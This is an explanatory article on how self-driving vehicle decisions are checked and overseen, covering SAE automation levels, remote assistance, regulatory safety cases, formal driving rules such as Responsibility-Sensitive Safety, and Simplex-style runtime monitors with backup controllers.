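# Overseeing the decisions of self-driving vehicles: runtime safeguards, safety cases and regulators

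## How a self-driving vehicle makes decisions and who can overrule it

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while engaged. Several companies run such systems on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat, mostly in robotaxis and freight trucks. In February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 3,000 vehicles that drove more than four million miles a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026).

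An automated driving system (ADS) chooses a path and speed many times a second, and in most current designs a model trained on driving data makes at least part of that choice. Engineers did not specify what the model will do in each situation and cannot test it in every one, so developers and governments have added other checks. Some are programs on the vehicle that can reject a path. Others are people: remote staff, managers who approve software releases, and officials who issue permits. These checks differ greatly in how quickly they can act and what they can change.

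### The driving task and its limits

Engineers use "driving" in a narrower sense than drivers do. Most of their vocabulary comes from J3016, a document from the engineering body SAE International. As quoted by ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as the "real-time operational and tactical functions" of operating a vehicle in traffic. Steering and braking are operational, and pulling out to pass is tactical. Deciding where to go is strategic and falls outside the task, so a robotaxi passenger who types in an address is not driving.

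No ADS on the road today performs this task everywhere. Each ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer designed it to operate. Part of an ODD can be a map, such as the new one that the California Department of Motor Vehicles approved for Waymo's driverless service on 21 November 2025. Waymo attached that map to a filing with the state's utilities commission.

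J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human supervises continually. At Level 3, the system drives by itself under defined conditions, but a human must take over after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle. A Level 4 system also drives under defined conditions, but doesn't need a human to take over to keep the risk down. A Level 5 system can drive in any conditions in which a human could. According to a standards reseller's listing of the new edition, SAE (2026) reworded its short descriptions of the levels in September 2026.

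Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether the user may have to perform the fallback, which is the response when something fails or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. The fallback consists of either taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable stopped state. FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), an entry in a European taxonomy, treats driving and fallback as distinct abilities, so a Level 3 ADS that can do all the driving within its ODD may still depend on its user for the fallback. A Level 4 ADS must perform the fallback itself, since the passenger may be asleep or there may be no passenger.

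A level describes who has which role by design, not how well they perform it, and SAE states that J3016 is not a safety standard. A developer who calls a system Level 4 is claiming that it is designed to work without a human fallback. Showing that the vehicle can operate safely without one requires separate evidence.

### One decision in two kinds of system

Suppose an automated driving system (ADS) comes up behind a delivery van double-parked on a two-way city street with its hazard lights on. In a modular system, separate programs handle the situation in sequence. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Sensors collect raw data, and a localization program works out where the vehicle is. Perception then turns the data into a list of objects with positions and velocities. Prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next several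 seconds, planning generates a path with speeds along it (a trajectory), and control converts the trajectory into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

The van is hard to classify because a parked vehicle and one waiting in a queue can look alike. VentureBeat's *Here's how Cruise's autonomous cars navigate double-parked cars* reported a solution that Cruise, a robotaxi company General Motors owned, described around 2019. The perception software considered the vehicle's distance from the road edge, its brake and hazard lights, and its distance from an intersection. It also considered context, since delivery trucks often double-park, as do drivers in streets with little free parking. A recurrent neural network, a type of model that carries information forward from one moment to the next, accumulated these cues until it could classify the vehicle as double-parked with some confidence.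 The planner used model predictive control. At each step, it simulated the Cruise car's motion a short way ahead, picked the best action and then repeated the calculation. The car had to yield to cyclists and oncoming cars before it moved out.

Engineers can read what each program in this chain passes to the next, and can add a check at any handover. One check might compare the object list with raw radar returns to see whether there is anything solid in a space that perception has marked as empty. Another might test the trajectory against a minimum distance and the traffic code, and a last one might limit a steering command to what the tyres can hold. But later checks rely on earlier outputs, including any mistakes in them. If perception misses an oncoming cyclist, a trajectory straight through the cyclist will pass a distance test that uses the same object list. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous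 Driving Training* (2026) lists this propagation of errors among the main weaknesses of modular designs.

An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained model. In its purest form, the model takes in camera images and other raw inputs and outputs steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the whole model together, so an error in the final output changes even the earliest stages of processing. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of CIL, a system that maps an image, some measurements and a high-level command directly to an action. Such a model may steer around the van competently even though no part of it corresponds to "van" or "double-parked", which leaves engineers fewer places to check it. They can test the inputs, for instance by checking whether dirt covers a camera, and they can test the output. But to judge the output, they need a source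 other than the model to establish where the van and the cyclist are.

Developers accept this loss because nobody can write rules for every odd thing that happens in a street. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who favour the end-to-end approach, argue that models trained on millions of hours of driving handle rare situations that hand-written rules miss. They cite Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024 for use under human supervision, which replaced thousands of lines of rule-based code with a single network. They describe their evidence as early, and a supervised system's performance is weaker evidence than it seems because a person is there to correct its errors.

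Some designs fall between these two extremes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded because many systems described this way keep a good deal of internal structure. Modular end-to-end designs have separate stages for perception, prediction and planning inside one jointly trained model, and engineers can read the output of each stage. Waymo's design also combines the two approaches. According to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, while a vision-language model makes slower judgements about unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to generate the trajectory. The components exchange learned numerical codes that humans cannot interpret, but they also produce explicit representations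 of objects and road elements. Waymo says one purpose of these representations is to support safety checks during driving.

The trajectory then goes to a separate validation layer, which tests it against physical limits and traffic law and blocks it if it fails, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo considers this a decisive advantage over rivals. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, warned that relying on a single end-to-end system is risky because even the best models hallucinate. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the engineering point is still valid. It is harder to tell how independent Waymo's own check is. In the 2025 description, the decoder that generates the trajectory also generates signals for validating it, and the 2026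 post describes the validation layer as itself AI-based. The validation layer would not catch a mistake it shares with the decoder.

### Who can intervene, and how fast

The validation layer is one example of a runtime monitor, a component that checks the ADS while it drives and can trigger a warning, a correction or a fallback. It belongs to the fastest of four layers of oversight. For the van they look like this:

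| Who or what acts | Time scale | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and monitors on board | Milliseconds to seconds | The monitor rejects the path around the van; the vehicle brakes, or a simpler backup controller takes over |
| Remote staff | Seconds to minutes | An agent confirms that the van is parked, or suggests a way past |
| The developer | Days | Managers hold back a software version, narrow the ODD or take vehicles off the road |
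| Regulators | Weeks to years | An authority grants, restricts or suspends permission, or changes the rules |

Only the first layer can prevent a collision that is already developing. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between a vehicle and its remote staff at about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than three metres in 250 milliseconds, and the agent still has to look at the picture and respond. Agents also don't watch the vehicles beforehand; they respond to requests from the ADS. Waymo had roughly 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 vehicles, about one for every 43.

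They send back advice, which the ADS can reject, so in this arrangement the human cannot overrule the software. Motional's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026) describes a procedure that fits the van well. The vehicle stops, requests help and transmits a proposed plan. The agent approves it or suggests another, for example two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pickup area, and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre only if its own sensors show that the way is safe. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of Motional's remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent, a drop Motional credits to better lane-change and avoidance software. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that a truck whose request goes unanswered should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla is an exception to the advice-only model because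 its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Some critics doubt that advising a vehicle can be clearly separated from driving it. *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, by the safety researcher Koopman, suggests that a Waymo vehicle might count as Level 2 for the few tens of seconds in which it asks for help, and as Level 4 again afterwards. This seems wrong if Waymo describes the remote agent's role accurately, because a Level 2 driver supervises continually and the agent does not. It looks more plausible if the ADS in practice follows whatever advice it receives. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that in one case a Waymo vehicle relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus whose stop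 sign was out. One case does not show how often the ADS catches such errors, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose even how often their staff intervene.

The developer acts more slowly but can change the driving policy itself, the part of an ADS that chooses a path and speed based on what the system perceives. If vehicles keep passing vans too closely, engineers can retrain the model, test the new version in simulation and send it to the whole fleet. Waymo says it deploys a new version only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) announced the publication of the criteria it uses. Because updates go to the whole fleet, a new fault in one can reach thousands of vehicles.

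Regulators are the slowest to act, and they mostly judge the developer's evidence rather than single manoeuvres. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, after about a decade of work. The regulation centres on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators turned to safety cases because a fixed list of pass/fail tests covers only the situations its writers anticipated, and others keep arising on open roads. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on such arguments, company safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods, according to a session record reproduced by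 GlobalAutoRegs.

### Three ways to cause harm

A safety argument has to cover harms with different causes. The simplest cause is a broken part, such as a camera or processor that stops working. ISO 26262, the international standard on functional safety for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. The usual remedies are backup components and self-tests.

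A vehicle can also cause harm when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards. A 2023 collision between a Cruise robotaxi and an emergency vehicle in San Francisco is an example. According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision*, the ADS identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, detected the risk and braked. The emergency vehicle had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light, which made its path hard to predict, and braking slowed the robotaxi but did not prevent the crash.

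Finally, the ADS may perceive everything correctly and do exactly what its developer intended, but that intention may be mistaken. The developer has to decide how long a vehicle should wait behind the van and how close it may pass, when waiting blocks the street and passing closely puts people at risk. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco rider said she had once sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture. Now, she said, the robotaxis go around, or "get closer to a car than a human driver would". heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* reports that when a video showed a Waymo vehicle in the oncoming lane for 30 seconds, the company defended the manoeuvre as a careful way around a possible fallen person. Waymo claims no malfunction, so anyone who thinks the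 manoeuvre was wrong is disputing the company's judgement.

ISO 21448 covers some of these cases because it counts a deficient specification as an insufficiency, but it does not specify how much clearance a vehicle must give a cyclist. Learned policies make the boundary even harder to draw. If a model learns to squeeze past vans from human drivers in its training data, it is not obvious that anyone designed the behaviour, and engineers may discover it only on the road. A monitor helps only if its limit is right. If engineers set its minimum clearance too low, it will approve the same bad pass every time.

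## Writing safe driving as rules a computer can check

Before a monitor can reject a path, engineers have to define an unacceptable path using quantities the vehicle can measure. For a computer to check a rule like "keep a safe distance", the rule has to state how hard the car ahead might brake, how quickly the ADS reacts and how well the vehicle's own brakes work. Researchers have written such rules for following distances, traffic lights and junctions, and for some of them have proved that a vehicle obeying the rule cannot cause a certain type of crash. Most of the debate is about the assumptions behind these proofs.

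### A following distance with a proof behind it

The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They concede that no vehicle can rule out every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a highway has no escape if one of them swerves. RSS is meant to ensure that the vehicle never causes a crash and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes. It expresses five common-sense rules mathematically. A driver should not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, insist on right of way when someone is already in the road, or drive carelessly where the view is blocked. A driver who can avoid a crash without causing another must do so.

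For the first rule, the model takes a bad case. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard, and the car behind speeds up until it reacts, then brakes only moderately. The gap is safe if the two still don't touch, which gives a minimum distance of

d = max(0, v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at no more than a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder. The front car is assumed to brake no harder than b_max. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third is its braking distance. The last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

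Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 miles an hour), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 3, b_max = 8 and b_min = 4 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before braking and 57.8 while braking, and the front car covers 25, so the gap must be 43.2 metres. That is about 2.2 seconds, slightly more than the two seconds driving instructors commonly teach. If the rear car commits to braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls to 23.9 metres, or 1.2 seconds.

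When the gap drops below d, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not set off while the gap is still unsafe. The proof that this prevents a crash is by induction. A crash cannot happen while the gap is safe, and when the gap stops being safe, there is just enough room for the proper response to work. The car therefore either regains a safe gap or stops without contact, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

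RSS handles sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards its neighbour, it must stop drifting. When many cars are nearby, the ADS works out its response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit. This would fail if the rules could require the car to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose definitions that avoid such contradictions.

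*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) expresses RSS in a formal logic for moving systems and verifies it. The preconditions include bounds on acceleration, braking and reaction time, and a safe gap at the start. If one of them is false, the conclusion no longer follows. Suppose a developer sets b_min at 6 and the vehicle follows at 23.9 metres, but a heavy load limits its braking to 4. In the worst case the formula covers, it hits the stopped car ahead at about 12 metres per second (28 miles an hour). *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes that the general proof, that nobody crashes at all, requires all traffic participants to satisfy certain constraints.

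### Who chooses the numbers

A vehicle can measure its own brakes but not how hard the car ahead can stop, so a high b_max is the cautious choice. With b_max set to infinity, the formula treats every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and the gap in the first example grows from 43.2 to 68.2 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They wanted regulators to set reasonable values, since these determine what drivers may assume about each other.

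In April 2022 the standards body IEEE published IEEE 2846, which lists a minimum set of assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, but leaves the numerical values to its users. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the drafting group decided that a model should allow only for what experience makes reasonably foreseeable, and not for people jumping sideways into the road at any moment. The standard covers any such model, not only RSS.

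A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to find values for a given scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and validate them by analysing the model's output. An amendment, IEEE 2846a-2025, covers reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios. Two developers can consider the same assumptions but choose different values, and so follow at quite different distances. To judge how far to rely on an RSS proof, a regulator has to ask for the values and the evidence behind them, such as measured braking on wet roads.

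### Traffic law as a formula

Traffic law contains many rules about order and timing, such as stopping before the line once the light has changed. Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. In *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights*, Aniculaesei and Elhajji (2025) used temporal logic to build a monitor for amber lights. They started from the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind most European road law, which forbids vehicles to pass an amber light unless they cannot stop safely.

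Their monitor calculates two distances from the stop line. One, d_stop, is the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop safely. The other, d_pass, is the farthest point from which it can still get across before the light turns red. If d_pass is shorter than d_stop, a vehicle between them can do neither, and traffic engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone. In slightly simplified notation, the rule for it is

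G( green(t−1) ∧ amber(t) ∧ d_pass < d < d_stop → X EmergencyBraking )

G means "always", ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies" and X means "at the next step". The formula requires that whenever the light was green one step ago and is amber now, and the vehicle is between d_pass and d_stop from the line, the vehicle makes an emergency stop at the next step. Two further formulas require it to brake gently when it reaches d_stop at a red or amber light, and to drive on if it is within d_pass when the light changes.

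Whoever translated the law into this formula chose to make it stricter. The Convention excuses a driver who cannot stop safely, but the formula requires the vehicle to brake hard in that situation, which may endanger anyone close behind. The program also differs from the formulas. The gentle-braking formula applies only when the distance exactly equals d_stop, but a vehicle at 70 kilometres an hour moves about a metre in 50 milliseconds and could easily skip that exact value. The program sensibly uses an inequality with a tolerance instead, so a proof about the formula does not automatically apply to the program.

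In 100 simulated runs at 30, 50 and 70 kilometres an hour, Aniculaesei and Elhajji found no traffic-light violations, and the monitor typically reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds. These results provide little evidence about the dilemma zone, because the runs were approaches to a red light on a straight road. Aniculaesei and Elhajji also used a manual driving system in place of the ADS, so the monitor has not yet corrected a real planner.

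### Correcting a path by as little as possible

*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that enforces rules by editing the vehicle's planned path, which is less blunt than an emergency stop. The program sits between the planner and the control software and checks each planned trajectory against Chinese traffic laws written in signal temporal logic. This logic gives a score for how far the plan is from breaking a law, as well as a yes or no. If the limit is 90 kilometres an hour and the plan peaks at 85, the score is 5. A score of zero or less means a violation, but REDriver edits the plan whenever the score falls below a chosen threshold, because the prediction of what other road users will do may be wrong.

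Sun and colleagues work through the example of a car that would roll just past the stop line as the light turns red. REDriver finds the first point in the plan where the score is below the threshold, which is six seconds ahead, when the car would be 8.15 metres from the line. It then calculates how much the score would change with each variable, such as speed or position, and edits the one with the most effect. Here that is position, so REDriver moves that point back by 7.7 metres and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. If an edit lowers the score, REDriver repeatedly halves the edit until the score improves.

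They tested it in simulation on two versions of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, using scenarios already known to make Apollo break the law. They ran each one 100 times. These are the results for the newer version at three junctions:

| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.7 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 of 100 runs lawful | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 95 | 35 |
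| T-junction | 45 | 50 | 43 |

The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average, and the average edit moved the path by less than a metre. A high threshold did worse because REDriver then changed plans that had nothing wrong with them. At the single-direction junction, it changed about 3 per cent of plans with a threshold of 0.7 and 43 per cent with a threshold of 1.0. REDriver achieved little at the T-junction, where heavy traffic often made Apollo issue a stop command, which overrides the planned path.

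At the first two junctions, Apollo mostly broke the law by hesitating at a green light, so REDriver's gains there came mostly from getting the car moving, which is useful but different from preventing crashes. Sun and colleagues also counted a law as enforced if more than half the runs complied, and they could not test some laws because the simulator lacked features such as fog lights. REDriver also treats the planner as a black box, so it can move a point on the planned path without checking that the car can physically follow the new path.

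Control barrier functions make small corrections too, but they build the vehicle's physics into the rule. Ames and colleagues (2017), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, applied them to adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The engineer defines a safety margin h that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. Each command must then satisfy

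rate of change of h ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. A filter checks the planner's command against this condition. If the command passes, the filter leaves it alone, and otherwise it solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest command that does pass.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is following one travelling at 18. The margin h is the gap minus the distance the following car travels in two seconds, and γ is 0.5 per second. The planner requests an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. With a gap of 44 metres, the margin is 4 metres, and the filter cuts the acceleration to zero. At 40 metres the margin is zero, and the filter brakes at 1 metre per second squared. A vehicle that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition keeps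 h from going below zero, provided that the model of its motion is accurate, the measurements are right and the brakes can deliver the deceleration the filter requires. The last of these assumptions would fail for many cars if the obstacle 40 metres ahead were a stationary truck, because the filter would then require braking of 10 metres per second squared. Engineers have to choose h so that a feasible command always exists.

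### Allowing for everything others might do

Reachability analysis is another way to seek a guarantee. The software calculates every position each road user could reach within set limits on acceleration and steering, rather than predicting one future for each. It accepts a path only if the vehicle stays clear of all those positions at each moment. According to Aniculaesei and Elhajji, Gao and colleagues check driving decisions this way over a short horizon, and Arfvidsson and colleagues have combined the method with temporal logic to control vehicles at a simulated T-junction.

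The difficulty is that the region a car could reach grows quickly. A car moving at 10 metres per second that can brake at 8 and accelerate at 3 metres per second squared could be between 6 and 26 metres farther on after two seconds, and between 6 and 64 metres after four. If the software assumes that the driver will obey a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, the four-second maximum falls to 53 metres, and assuming that the driver stays in lane removes much more of the region. Pek and colleagues (2020) take this approach in *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents*. Their method calculates everything that others could legally do and keeps a safe fallback path ready.

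The guarantee is that no collision will occur within the period calculated, as long as everyone stays within the assumed limits and the vehicle follows its path accurately. It extends beyond that period only if the path ends somewhere the vehicle can safely remain, usually at a standstill out of the way. The legal version of the guarantee, which assumes that others obey traffic law, doesn't cover a driver who speeds or jumps a red light. Choosing the limits involves much the same trade-off as choosing b_max in RSS, since wider limits cover more behaviour but leave the vehicle less room to drive.

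### When two rules cannot both hold

Suppose the double-parked van stands beside a solid centre line, and its driver is unloading at the side. The ADS can wait, cross the line or squeeze past within its lane, and each option breaks some rule. One solution is to write exceptions into the rules, as Britain's Highway Code does by letting drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle if the road is clear. But exceptions multiply, and scoring like REDriver's cannot express that one law matters more than another, because the score for several laws together is the lowest of their individual scores.

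Censi and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, proposed ranking the rules. They developed the method for the cars of nuTonomy, a company that later became part of Motional. Each rule gives an outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. To compare two paths under a complete ranking, the planner looks for the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, and the path with the lower score wins, however it does on the rules below. For the van, a rulebook might look like this, with the highest-ranked rule on the left:

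| Path | Do not collide | Keep clear of people | Do not block the road for over 30 seconds | Do not cross a solid line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.4 m too close | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 5 minutes too long | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 m over |

The vehicle first rules out squeezing past because that would endanger the driver. It rules out waiting next, so it crosses the line, as long as the oncoming lane is clear. If engineers swapped the last two columns, it would wait behind the van until the driver left. Without the 30-second allowance, the vehicle would cross a solid line to save a moment behind a slow cyclist.

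Censi and colleagues let engineers leave some pairs of rules unranked, so the rulebook alone cannot decide between some paths. This is useful where law and local custom are unclear, and a developer can add an order for a particular country later. Ranking makes the priorities visible, so a regulator can read them and object. But under a strict ranking, no amount of benefit on lower-ranked rules can make up for a tiny violation of a higher-ranked one, and engineers have to design the scores with that in mind.

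### Caution, blame and eyesight

A common complaint about formal rules is that they make vehicles overcautious. A vehicle following a worst-case rule leaves room for events that rarely happen, and on a busy road other drivers will fill a 43-metre gap. Aniculaesei and Elhajji cite research suggesting that overcautious automated vehicles at junctions cause delays that raise the risk of rear-end and sideswipe collisions.

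Defenders reply that the parameters can be tuned, and that an ADS which reacts faster and brakes harder than a person can justify a shorter gap. Wang (2024), in *High-level Decision Making under Safety Constraints for Autonomous Vehicles*, offers a better reply. He extends RSS to more kinds of junction and to hidden areas, then relaxes it where the vehicle has better information. A vehicle that tracks a hidden stretch of road over time, for example, need not always assume that a fast car is about to come out of it. In simulation, his learned policy drove more like a human than rule-based ones did. Relaxing a rule because the vehicle has better information is very different from shortening the gap because other drivers are impatient, which means accepting that the assumption behind the rule will sometimes fail.

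The objection about blame is more fundamental, because RSS defines safety as not being responsible for a crash, and a vehicle can meet that definition while people get hurt. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red signal beside a crossing. The vehicle has a green light and may drive at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the vehicle is too close to stop, the vehicle is not responsible under RSS. Many human drivers would slow down if the pedestrian were a small child. No proof can show that RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving in the right place, a line that *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes as social because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

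The reply is that some such line is unavoidable, because a vehicle that guarded against every possible act by others could not drive at all. RSS also requires evasive action when someone else fails to respond properly, but only once the situation is dangerous. It assumes that the other party will carry on as before, and the manoeuvre must not break the vehicle's obligations to anyone else. Freedom from blame is a reasonable minimum to demand of a planner, but it is a poor measure of safety, because crashes that are someone else's fault also injure people.

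All of these methods also depend on what the vehicle perceives. The RSS proof concerns decisions made by hardware and software that work without error, and Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data. For example, in simulation, the amber-light monitor detected every relevant light up to 76 metres away, but within 25 metres it also treated lights for other lanes as its own. Below 10 metres, it made three or four such mistakes each time.

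Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems should be able to detect any object, so that one can catch what the other misses. The benefit depends on how independent their failures are.

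## Monitors and backup controllers on board

A rule for safe driving protects people only if a component on the vehicle applies it and has a safer action ready when a plan fails. Most such arrangements derive from the Simplex architecture, a form of doer/checker design. Control engineers developed Simplex in the 1990s to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to upgrade controllers while the machines were running. Its proof of safety assumes that the monitor has the correct position of every object, and getting those positions is the main difficulty on a public road.

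### How control passes to a backup and returns

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a system with three parts. The main controller, which may be a neural network, performs well but carries no guarantee. The backup controller is simple and often does little more than stop the machine. A runtime monitor switches between them. *Certified Control*, an MIT-led paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes a similar design in the Boeing 777, where a complex main controller runs alongside a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

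At each step, the main controller proposes a command. The monitor calculates where the command would take the vehicle and whether the backup controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there. If it could, the command goes through to the steering and brakes. Otherwise the monitor discards the command and gives control to the backup.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck, and the main controller keeps commanding it to hold that speed. The backup controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which takes 33.3 metres to stop the car. Switching to the backup takes 0.2 seconds, or another 4 metres, so it needs 37.3 metres in total. The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, during which the car covers 2 metres. At 40 metres from the truck, the monitor can accept the main controller's command, because the car will still be 38 metres away at the next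 check. At 38 metres it must switch, because only 36 metres would remain at the next check. If it waited until 35 metres, the car would hit the truck at about 5 metres per second, even with the backup braking.

Engineers define two regions of vehicle states. The safe region contains every state in which the vehicle is within its limits and has hit nothing. The recovery region is smaller and contains only the states from which the backup controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the vehicle leaves the recovery region. A weaker backup has a smaller recovery region, so the monitor has to switch earlier. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) calls a command unrecoverable if it would take the system, within one time step, to a state where the backup's guarantee no longer holds.

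In traditional Simplex, according to the same paper, the backup then stays in control permanently. This suits a test rig better than a car, which has to drive on after braking for a cyclist. Newer designs can return control to the main controller once the vehicle is well inside the recovery region. Some also set a minimum time under the backup, because switching rapidly between two controllers can make a vehicle unstable even if each is stable alone. For the robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), this minimum was 12.45 seconds, which kept the robot under its backup for long stretches. A car that drove overcautiously for 12 seconds after every intervention would disrupt fast traffic.

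*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (2020) finds that a safety backup can significantly degrade a learned controller's performance, and proposes retraining the controller on the backup's interventions. Engineers must also verify both the monitor and the backup for the original proof to hold. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) presents a version that guarantees safety even if neither controller has been verified.

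### Safe driving on the wrong route

In *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied Simplex to a learned driving policy. The main controller in their system, Simplex-Drive, learned by trial and error. The backup avoids any velocity that would lead to a collision if other vehicles kept to their present course, and a verified unit switches between the two. They proved the design correct and report that, in simulated lane changes in dense traffic, it always stayed safe without losing performance, even when the learned policy strayed. However, the simulations covered only one manoeuvre, and the backup assumes that other vehicles will hold their course, which real drivers do not always do.

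A monitor that checks only for collisions will accept a plan that is safe at every moment but leads into a closed street. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that predicts several steps ahead and also rejects commands that would skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted zone or use up the remaining fuel budget. They inserted faults of these kinds into a planner's commands in a simple highway simulator and ran each method 108 times, with varying traffic and three checkpoint layouts.

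| Method | Missions completed | Fault detection rate | Restricted-zone violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules checked at the current moment only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules checked several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

A monitor that checked the rules only at the current moment detected many faults but saved no missions, because by then it was usually too late. The predictive monitor failed for a similar reason. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback activated but did not prevent the failure, and 24 of them involved a failure of basic driving safety. The fallback only followed the lane and slowed down, and it had no verified recovery region like the one in Simplex.

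In runs without faults, the monitor also rejected 8 per cent of good commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11 per cent at six and 2 per cent at eight. These figures follow no clear pattern, and the mission success rates for the same runs are all multiples of one sixth, so each setting probably had very few runs.

### Why perception is the weak point

Chow and colleagues argue that Simplex is not enough for cars because it treats the controller as the part most likely to fail, when a car's perception system is more complicated and makes more errors. In a standard Simplex design, the monitor and the backup both rely on the main system's interpretation of the sensor data. So the safety argument has to show that a large neural network interprets every scene correctly, and nobody can specify exactly what a correct interpretation is for every image.

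They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when there is danger) and sound (it prevents crashes across a wide range of typical conditions), and they argue that a conventional monitor cannot be all three, even with its own simple perception software. For example, a monitor that brakes only when at least 10 per cent of its lidar points come from something close can miss a motorcycle, which may block fewer points than that. With a much lower threshold, it brakes for snowflakes. Software that filters out the snow would help with both problems but is probably too complex to verify. Ordinary automatic emergency braking is not sound, because it may brake too late to avoid a crash. A monitor that applies RSS using the car's full perception can be honest and sound, but not verifiable.

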